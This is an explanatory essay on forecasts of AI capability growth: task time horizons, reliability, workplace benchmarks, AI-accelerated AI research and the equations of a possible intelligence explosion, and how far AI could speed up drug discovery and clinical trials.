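Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend and conclude that by mid-2028, AI will complete tasks that take an expert several months. The calculation is short. From September 2026 to June 2028 is 21 months. Starting from a 40-hour horizon and counting 160 working hours to a month, the result depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in 21 months | 50% horizon in June 2028 |
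|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 128-fold | 32 working months |
| 3.6 months | 57-fold | 14 working months |
| 7 months | 8-fold | 2 working months |

Even the old, slower trend reaches two months, so "several months" doesn't need the fastest growth to continue. It does need several other things to be true:

- Growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. That is a good description of the past, but it can't show how long the causes of the growth will last.
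- A tenfold increase in length means about the same thing everywhere on the scale. It doesn't, according to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This probably exaggerated progress while models were crossing that range. Today's horizons are well beyond it.
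- The human timings are roughly right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At a three-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast by less than four months. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time itself could be wrong.
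- Real projects resemble the test tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and its timings are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who already knows the project. A month of work by this measure might take an experienced employee much less.

The last of these seems the most doubtful, and better timing of the tasks wouldn't settle it.

### Unattended work

No company would leave its payroll to a copy that fails every second time. At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) pointed out in *tdko's Shortform*. Putting that figure into METR's formula gives a b of about 0.8, and from there the rest of the curve follows:

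| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about half a minute |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. But it expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others. If they do, and the doubling time is three months, models would reach 99% reliability on two-hour tasks about two years after they first reached 50%.

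Small differences in reliability matter a great deal when each step of a project depends on the last. If a project has 20 steps and any failure ruins it, a copy with a 99% chance of success at each step finishes 82% of projects, while a copy with an 80% chance finishes about 1%.

Copies of the same model tend to fail at the same tasks, which limits how much running more of them helps. METR found that on tasks of roughly GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More copies could therefore complete at most about two-thirds of these tasks.

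People also fail at long tasks, so 99% reliability may be an unfair standard for many jobs. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the length of task at which AI and people are equally reliable. For Claude Opus 4.5, that horizon would drop from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes if well-paid people could do about twice as well as METR's participants did on the longest tasks. Under the same assumption, the post's estimate of when AI reaches human reliability moves only from early to late 2026.

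Success rates also leave out much of what makes a worker dependable. *Towards a science of AI agent reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, February 2026) measured whether agents behave the same way each time, cope with small changes to a task, know when they are likely to be wrong, and avoid serious harm when they fail. Across 14 models, recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. A company deciding whether to supervise an agent may care more about whether the agent flags its doubtful answers than about how many mistakes it makes.

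### Tests across occupations

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and film editors. Experienced professionals based the tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a care plan, on their own work. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

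The Remote Labor Index, released a month after GDPval by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, produced a very different result. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects well enough that a reasonable client would accept the work. It uses 240 projects in areas such as architecture, video and game design. The best agent at launch, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of them. That result is more than a year old and is weak evidence about current models.

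The two tests measure different things. Each GDPval task comes with the background documents and requires one well-defined product. A freelance project may involve dozens of files that have to work together, and a client will reject a building plan with a missing staircase even if the rest is excellent. An AI could therefore beat experts at producing most individual documents and still be unable to replace a freelancer.

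The coding company Cognition applies a similar standard to programming in FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026. It tests whether a project's maintainer, who decides what goes into the program, would accept a change written by AI. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%.

Newer tests like this one are needed because scores on older ones no longer show which models are better. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real faults in open-source programs. In February 2026, OpenAI said the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Once the best models solve nearly every fair question, the remaining differences in score depend largely on luck, memorized answers and faulty questions.

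### From passing tests to saving time

In 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers on open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a strong reason not to rely on people's own estimates of the time AI saves them, although the trial was small and used AI tools from early 2025.

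METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial may well have underestimated the benefit.

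AI-written code that passes automatic tests can still need more human work. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), Whitfill, Wu and colleagues asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic checks. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. A change can fix the bug and still be badly written or break something that the tests don't cover.

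Ramez Naam makes a broader version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizon of the best models was 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

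Part of this gap comes from the method. METR hadn't measured all of these models, so Naam converts their scores on an Epoch AI index into time horizons. Some requests inside a company may also be impossible as stated. If more than a fifth of them were, no worker could succeed 80% of the time on tasks of any length. Even so, a 33-fold gap is too large to dismiss, and METR also found that AI does much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

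Several large software rewrites in 2026 show what AI can do under better conditions. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. One engineer supervised the translation of about 535,000 lines in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex. The engineer who did most of that work said the AI cost about $120,000, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

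The rewrites are strong evidence that AI can save a lot of work, and they are hard to reconcile with a horizon of 12 minutes. But they don't show a horizon of years, because much of a rewrite is, by METR's definition, many shorter tasks. The old program specifies almost exactly what the new one must do, so agents can compare the two, and they can translate many parts at the same time.

### Does ability rise in every profession at once?

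The evidence suggests that AI ability rises first where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI studied whether AI progress has sped up and found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models on such work by having them try a problem many times and rewarding correct answers. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

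METR's November update included two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). No model passed Epoch AI's trial of AI on its own staff's work either, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

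METR found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. How long a profession lags behind software depends on the doubling time. If AI's horizon in a profession is a hundredth of its horizon in software, that profession is 6.6 doublings behind. That is about 20 months if horizons double every three months, but nearly four years if they double every seven months.

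Amodei's forecast of geniuses in most fields could therefore still come true within a few years of AI mastering software, if AI ability in the slower fields keeps growing at the same rate. That growth is least certain in work that depends on judgement, where developers have no easy way to score a model's answers.

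## Could AI research speed itself up?

AI already helps its developers build better AI, and at Anthropic it seems to have nearly doubled the pace of improvement. It is much less certain that this feedback could keep accelerating progress without ever more chips and people. Published estimates disagree on whether it could, and the simplest calculations ignore the chips that AI researchers need for experiments.

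Chan and colleagues expect that AI may automate AI research before most other work. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, and many of its results have a clear measure of success, such as the cost of training a model to a given standard. Automating it would also give a company a major advantage over its rivals, and AI companies know their own work better than they know the work of a hospital.

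Other fields would benefit because better software runs on chips that already exist. If researchers halve the computing power that a copy needs, the same data centre can run twice as many AI biologists, lawyers and programmers. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all AI research, even today's efficiency gains would multiply the automated research workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. A hundredfold increase would take about 22 months if costs fell 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, which includes the effect of cheaper hardware.

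### How much of the work does AI do?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Success varied widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

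OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, says that by mid-August, agents in the research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI said it now had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Given October's 46% success rate on much shorter tasks, that direction is important.

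At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. To calculate this, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Tadepalli notes that the company didn't publish the list or the ratings, so outsiders can't tell which tasks make up the 26%.

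At OpenAI, AI use per researcher, measured in tokens, rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments rose only 1.6-fold. Tokens doubled almost seven times, so each doubling came with about 7% more experiments. Agents may also have made the experiments better, which a simple count would miss. But OpenAI also had more computing power by then, so agents may not have caused the whole increase.

Code output has risen much faster. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic models, this increase implies that each researcher's output has more than doubled (Kwa 2026). The argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with its conclusion.

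METR also studied the overall pace of progress, during 11 weeks its staff spent at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

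*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Based on the central figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. This is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, but outsiders can't fully check it because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative.

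Anthropic and Redwood Research had earlier disagreed about how large a productivity gain would double overall progress. After its staff reported in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. METR's later estimate fits Redwood's guess better, because a 40-fold gain would be far beyond anything in the surveys.

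### Can AI choose the right research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. AI's judgement in research seems to be improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by Claude and by people. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

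AI can also propose promising ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a study by Si and colleagues (2025) with more than 100 language-processing researchers, AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. Carrying out a whole project is harder. Trehan and Chopra (2026) examined four attempts by AI to do research on its own and found weaknesses in both its ideas and its execution.

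AI systems have had some complete successes in research. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper. The paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. They also cite an AI safety problem on which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions than human experts did.

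How well models do AI research depends heavily on the kind of problem. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A model could be better than experts at improving a known method but worse at working out why an experiment went wrong.

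### When would progress accelerate?

The idea production function shows how full automation could create an accelerating loop:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. When people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. When AI does all of it, doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles E. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives

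growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1.

The substitution is less convincing when models become more capable instead of cheaper to run, because it then depends on assuming that a given improvement in training efficiency is equivalent to the same proportional increase in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable.

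In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three subfields of AI from past progress and the number of people publishing papers. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09), and the interval for the third subfield is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, from a different study.

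### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues average the three subfields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent improvements in training efficiency. Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

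By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes late. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take 17 months, compared with about 40 months at the original pace, so the average speed-up is only about 2.4 times.

The result also depends on the starting pace. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If the first doubling took eight months, reaching ten times the starting pace would take about 30 months.

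Taken literally, the equation implies infinitely many more doublings in the two months after the ninth. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain that real systems usually meet obstacles long before such a point, which bends the curve into an S shape. No one knows when that would happen for AI research. One possible obstacle, which the equation leaves out, is Trammell's limit on how much research labour can work in parallel.

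### Did researchers or chips cause the progress?

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, as if researchers made one another more productive instead of duplicating work. The estimate is probably this high because AI companies also bought far more chips during the same years, and comparing progress only with the number of researchers attributes some of the chips' effect to the researchers. In a software-only loop the number of chips stays fixed, so extra researchers would add less than the historical estimate implies.

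Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that some software improvements work best at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when developers use a lot of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed such methods because they expected to have more chips. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for other methods.

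Even a small correction to λ could remove the acceleration. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls to 0.99. But a lower λ may also mean a lower β, since the historical record is mostly evidence about their ratio. Halving both leaves r unchanged but increases the time to reach a tenfold pace from 17 months to about 32.

Other errors could make the published estimates of r too low. Most of the estimates omit improvements made after a model's initial training, such as further training and better tools. A more capable model may also contribute more than any number of weaker copies.

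### Do more researchers need more chips?

Automated AI researchers would need chips to test ideas as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might have far more ideas than they could test.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used changes in relative prices to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. The main uncertainty is how large a useful experiment has to be.

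Suppose a test is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much computing power as a leading training run. More efficient software improves the tests and the training run equally, so a company can still run only a hundred tests with the computing power of one training run. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible under an assumption like this. If small tests instead stay informative as models improve, each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many, and the shortage of computing power matters much less.

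Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, which supports the second possibility. Models that choose experiments well would help too. But an episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing power used for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59% within a week. Work on other models absorbed about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for it.

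### How long does each cycle take?

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the 17-month example, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months. If each improvement had to wait for a new model trained from scratch, progress could not follow that schedule.

Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly training an existing model further, or by using more efficient methods so that a new one reaches the same ability sooner. Forethought considers these workarounds plausible enough that an intelligence explosion could still happen, though more slowly. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much the workarounds can help.

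Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much the wait matters. The paper defines a reproduction number, R, which compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder further progress becomes. When R is above 1, a small gain grows from one cycle to the next, but its growth rate can never exceed

ln(R) / τ

where τ is the time before an improvement contributes to a better successor. If R is 2 and τ is three months, the gain can double at most once every three months. Extra researchers can't raise that ceiling unless they shorten the cycle or increase R.

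### Does the loop need more copies or better ones?

The equation treats better copies and more copies as the same thing. Tadepalli separates them and finds that an intelligence explosion needs both. If copies get cheaper but not more capable, the tasks that people still do hold up the research. If they only get more capable, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. In the long run, whether progress accelerates depends on the slower of the two improvements.

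Tadepalli calculates separate versions of r for efficiency and capability. For efficiency, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, or 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people, which gives an r of 3.45. Both figures are above 1, but their 95% intervals include values below 1 (0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability).

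In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs are too poorly known. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust finding. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ tenfold, so measuring it better would do more to settle the question than measuring any other input. The model omits the chips needed for experiments, and including them would probably make explosions rarer.

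### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated research could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. They measure ability with Epoch AI's capability index and multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, meaning how fast software efficiency grows relative to research effort, which they put at about 1
- the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index, which is the least certain
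- the points gained for each unit of growth in software efficiency (on a logarithmic scale), which they put at about 6.5

The product must be above 1, so one extra point must increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this test, switching to it would need to have made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Even if the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported is accurate, that is only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

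At 9% per point, the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. It could still make progress a bit more than twice as fast as without the feedback, if companies keep adding people and chips. So a doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic could happen even if the loop can't yet sustain itself. Burtsev also warns that rapid progress alone doesn't show self-amplification, and that a self-amplifying loop may at first look like ordinary acceleration.

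The 15% threshold is uncertain. It is based on software efficiency tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold annual growth. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. However, research effort may have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

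Ramez Naam, who is much more sceptical, estimated in September 2026 that the loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. If he is measuring the same kind of strength, the feedback would add only about 11% to 25% to the pace of progress. That range is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate for Anthropic, though it would fit the lowest of METR's alternative figures.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not improve AI equally in every field. Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration, in easily checked work such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could also be brief, because some gains have a limit. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. After such an acceleration, a biology laboratory might get many more copies of an AI for the same money,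 but the copies would be little better at biology.

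## How soon could faster biology reach patients?

If AI made drug discovery ten times faster and changed nothing else, a typical new medicine would still take more than six years to reach patients. Most of that time is spent testing the drug in people, and extra copies of a model can't make a patient's body respond sooner. The most optimistic forecasts therefore depend on AI finding much better drugs and on hospitals and regulators running the trials faster.

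### What the optimists expect

Amodei expects that within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, doctors will be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most genetic diseases and prevent Alzheimer's. He thinks new cancer cases and cancer deaths could both fall by 95% or more. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%, so his cancer forecast goes beyond even the "compressed 21st century".

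Amodei bases his prediction of a doubled human lifespan on the 20th century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75. He concedes that this rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, whereas the next doubling would require slowing ageing itself. Some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. But nobody could confirm within ten years that a treatment lets people live to 150. At best, researchers could show that it slows some measurable sign of ageing, and Amodei guesses that the field most needs reliable measures of this kind.

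Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), he hoped drug discovery would take months instead of years "in the next couple of years". He was more cautious in a podcast interview reported by Hvylya, where he expected a complete drug design engine within five to ten years and thought trials and regulation would then be the harder problem. Altman also accepts that faster discovery would not remove those steps.

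Amodei makes the boldest claim about the trials themselves. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo quotes him as suggesting in an interview that trials will take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, a geneticist by training who co-founded a project to make trials easier to run, thinks he is wrong.

### From target to pharmacy

Most drug projects start with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. Researchers look for a substance that blocks or changes the target, then improve the substance and test it in animals. Trials in people follow in three phases, and then a regulator decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug. The process typically takes over a decade and costs more than $2 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and about 90% of the drugs that enter trials fail.

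The table below divides this process by type of work. The trial figures come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The discovery figure comes from Insilico Medicine (2026), an AI drug company that benefits if the traditional route looks slow.

| Stage | What takes the time | Typical length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a drug | Thinking and laboratory work | 2.5 to 4 years | – |
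| Animal tests | Living bodies | Months or more | – |
| Phase 1, safety and dose: 20 to 100 people | Living bodies and recruitment | Several months | 70% |
| Phase 2, first signs of benefit: up to several hundred patients | Living bodies and recruitment | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| Phase 3, proof of benefit: 300 to 3,000 patients | Living bodies and recruitment | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |
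| Approval | Regulation | About 6 months for a priority drug | – |

The stages often add up to less than the usual decade. Part of the difference is the time companies need between stages to analyse results, raise money and prepare the next trial.

Teslo puts the average Phase 3 success rate at 57.8%, about twice the FDA's figure. Of 100 drugs that enter trials, 70 pass Phase 1 and 23 go on to pass Phase 2. At Teslo's rate, 13 of those then pass Phase 3, compared with about 6 at the FDA's. The usual estimate of the overall success rate, 10%, lies between the two.

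On either figure, more drugs fail in Phase 2, when researchers first learn whether a drug helps against the disease, than at any other stage. A molecule can hit its target perfectly and still fail because the target matters less to the disease than researchers thought. AI that designs better molecules won't prevent these failures unless it also gets better at choosing targets.

Suppose a drug takes ten years, four for discovery and six for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls to 0.4 + 6 = 6.4 years. By Amdahl's law, even instant discovery would still leave the six years of trials and approval.

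Insilico's own results are well short of a tenfold speedup. The company takes 12 to 18 months on average to choose a drug candidate ready for formal safety testing, and says traditional methods take 2.5 to 4 years. At the midpoints, Insilico is 2.6 times as fast and saves two years.

### What higher success rates would add

If half of all drugs passed their trials instead of a tenth, the same number of drugs entering trials would produce five times as many medicines. Each approved medicine would also cost less, because its price would have to cover fewer failures. But the higher pass rate would not shorten the trials of any one drug.

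Higher success rates save time when researchers need the results of one trial to design the next drug. Suppose finding a drug for a disease takes three attempts, and each has to wait for the full results of the one before. This is a simplification, since most unsuccessful drugs fail before the end of Phase 3.

| | One attempt | Three attempts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 years | 30 years |
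| Discovery ten times faster | 6.4 years | 19.2 years |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials and approval in one year | 1.4 years | 4.2 years |

In the second row, an AI that got the drug right on the first try would therefore save almost 13 years, far more than it would save by speeding up the discovery of a single drug. This is a strong argument for the optimists, and it's easy to miss if you look only at how long each drug takes.

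The table also shows how much Amodei's forecast depends on short trials. He expects radical change in 5 to 10 years, even though some treatments will need "a few tries". That leaves time for only one full attempt if trials take as long as they do now, but at least three if they take one year. Companies could also run many projects side by side.

### Faster discovery in practice

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports one of the clearest tests of how well AI can design proteins. Claude designed minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a target, so this resembles an early step in drug design. Designing minibinders has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target.

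Claude worked on its own for 24 or 48 hours per session, using publicly available programs that design proteins and predict their shapes. People approved requests for things like network access but gave no scientific guidance. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets.

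| Model and set-up | Designs that attached |
|---|---|
| Typical protein design project | 10% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1% |

Results varied a lot between targets. On RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked when it handled one target at a time, compared with 3.7% of the entries in an open competition. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein worked. Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira, but the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why. These mixed results are a reason to try several models on the same target.

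The laboratory tests still took weeks. If designing a protein used to take eight weeks and testing it takes four, cutting the design time to two days makes design and testing together almost three times as fast. Anthropic cautions that minibinders are not a standard type of drug, and that attaching to the target is only the start of making a drug.

In a second experiment in the same report, Claude Opus 5 took 19 minutes to work out the purity of a chemical compound from a laboratory's raw files. It got 96.4%, and the laboratory got 96.33%. A chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour for the whole analysis. But the laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement, mainly because samples wait in a queue, so having an AI available at any moment matters more here than its speed.

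Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) describes Biomni, an AI agent from Stanford University. Biomni took 20 minutes to complete a search for genetic variants linked to a trait, a kind of study that can take months. It also analysed more than 450 files from wearable devices in 35 minutes, which would take an expert an estimated three weeks. These times cover only the analysis. Collecting the data takes as long as before, as it did in the mouse-brain study. At another Stanford laboratory, a single experiment that switches off a few hundred genes can cost more than $20,000, so the researchers are testing whether Claude can choose the genes better than people do.

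Automated laboratories can speed up the physical work of running experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory, read the results and designed the next round. Over six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, it cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. The robots ran thousands of reactions side by side, but each round could start only after the previous one had finished. The reactions took place outside living cells, which makes them much faster than experiments on growing tissue or animals.

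Scientists who have tried these tools are positive but still check the output. For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed three users of Anthropic's research software. One, Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute, said it wrote literature reviews much faster than people but made occasional mistakes and was weak at judging study quality. That weakness matters in drug research, where researchers can spend years on a target because of one unreliable paper.

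### AI-designed drugs in human trials

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The label itself is disputed, because a company may use AI to pick the target, design the molecule, predict its behaviour or all three. The most advanced candidates are:

| Drug | Disease | Stage | Next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | FDA review | Decision in March 2027 |
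| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Phase 3, about 320 patients | Results in October 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Two Phase 3 trials, 786 patients each | Results in late 2028 to early 2029 |

Rentosertib has the strongest claim to being called an AI-discovered drug because Insilico used AI to find both its target and the molecule itself. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the disease without reversing it.

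Xu and colleagues published the Phase 2a results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. On the highest daily dose, patients could breathe out 98.4 mL more air on average than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL. The trial mainly tested safety, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports similar rates of side effects in all groups.

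The result is promising, but the trial was very small, with about 18 patients in each of four groups, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. Insilico then skipped the usual larger Phase 2b trial in China and went straight to Phase 3, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. That saves time but makes Phase 3 riskier, because it will be the first large test of whether the drug works.

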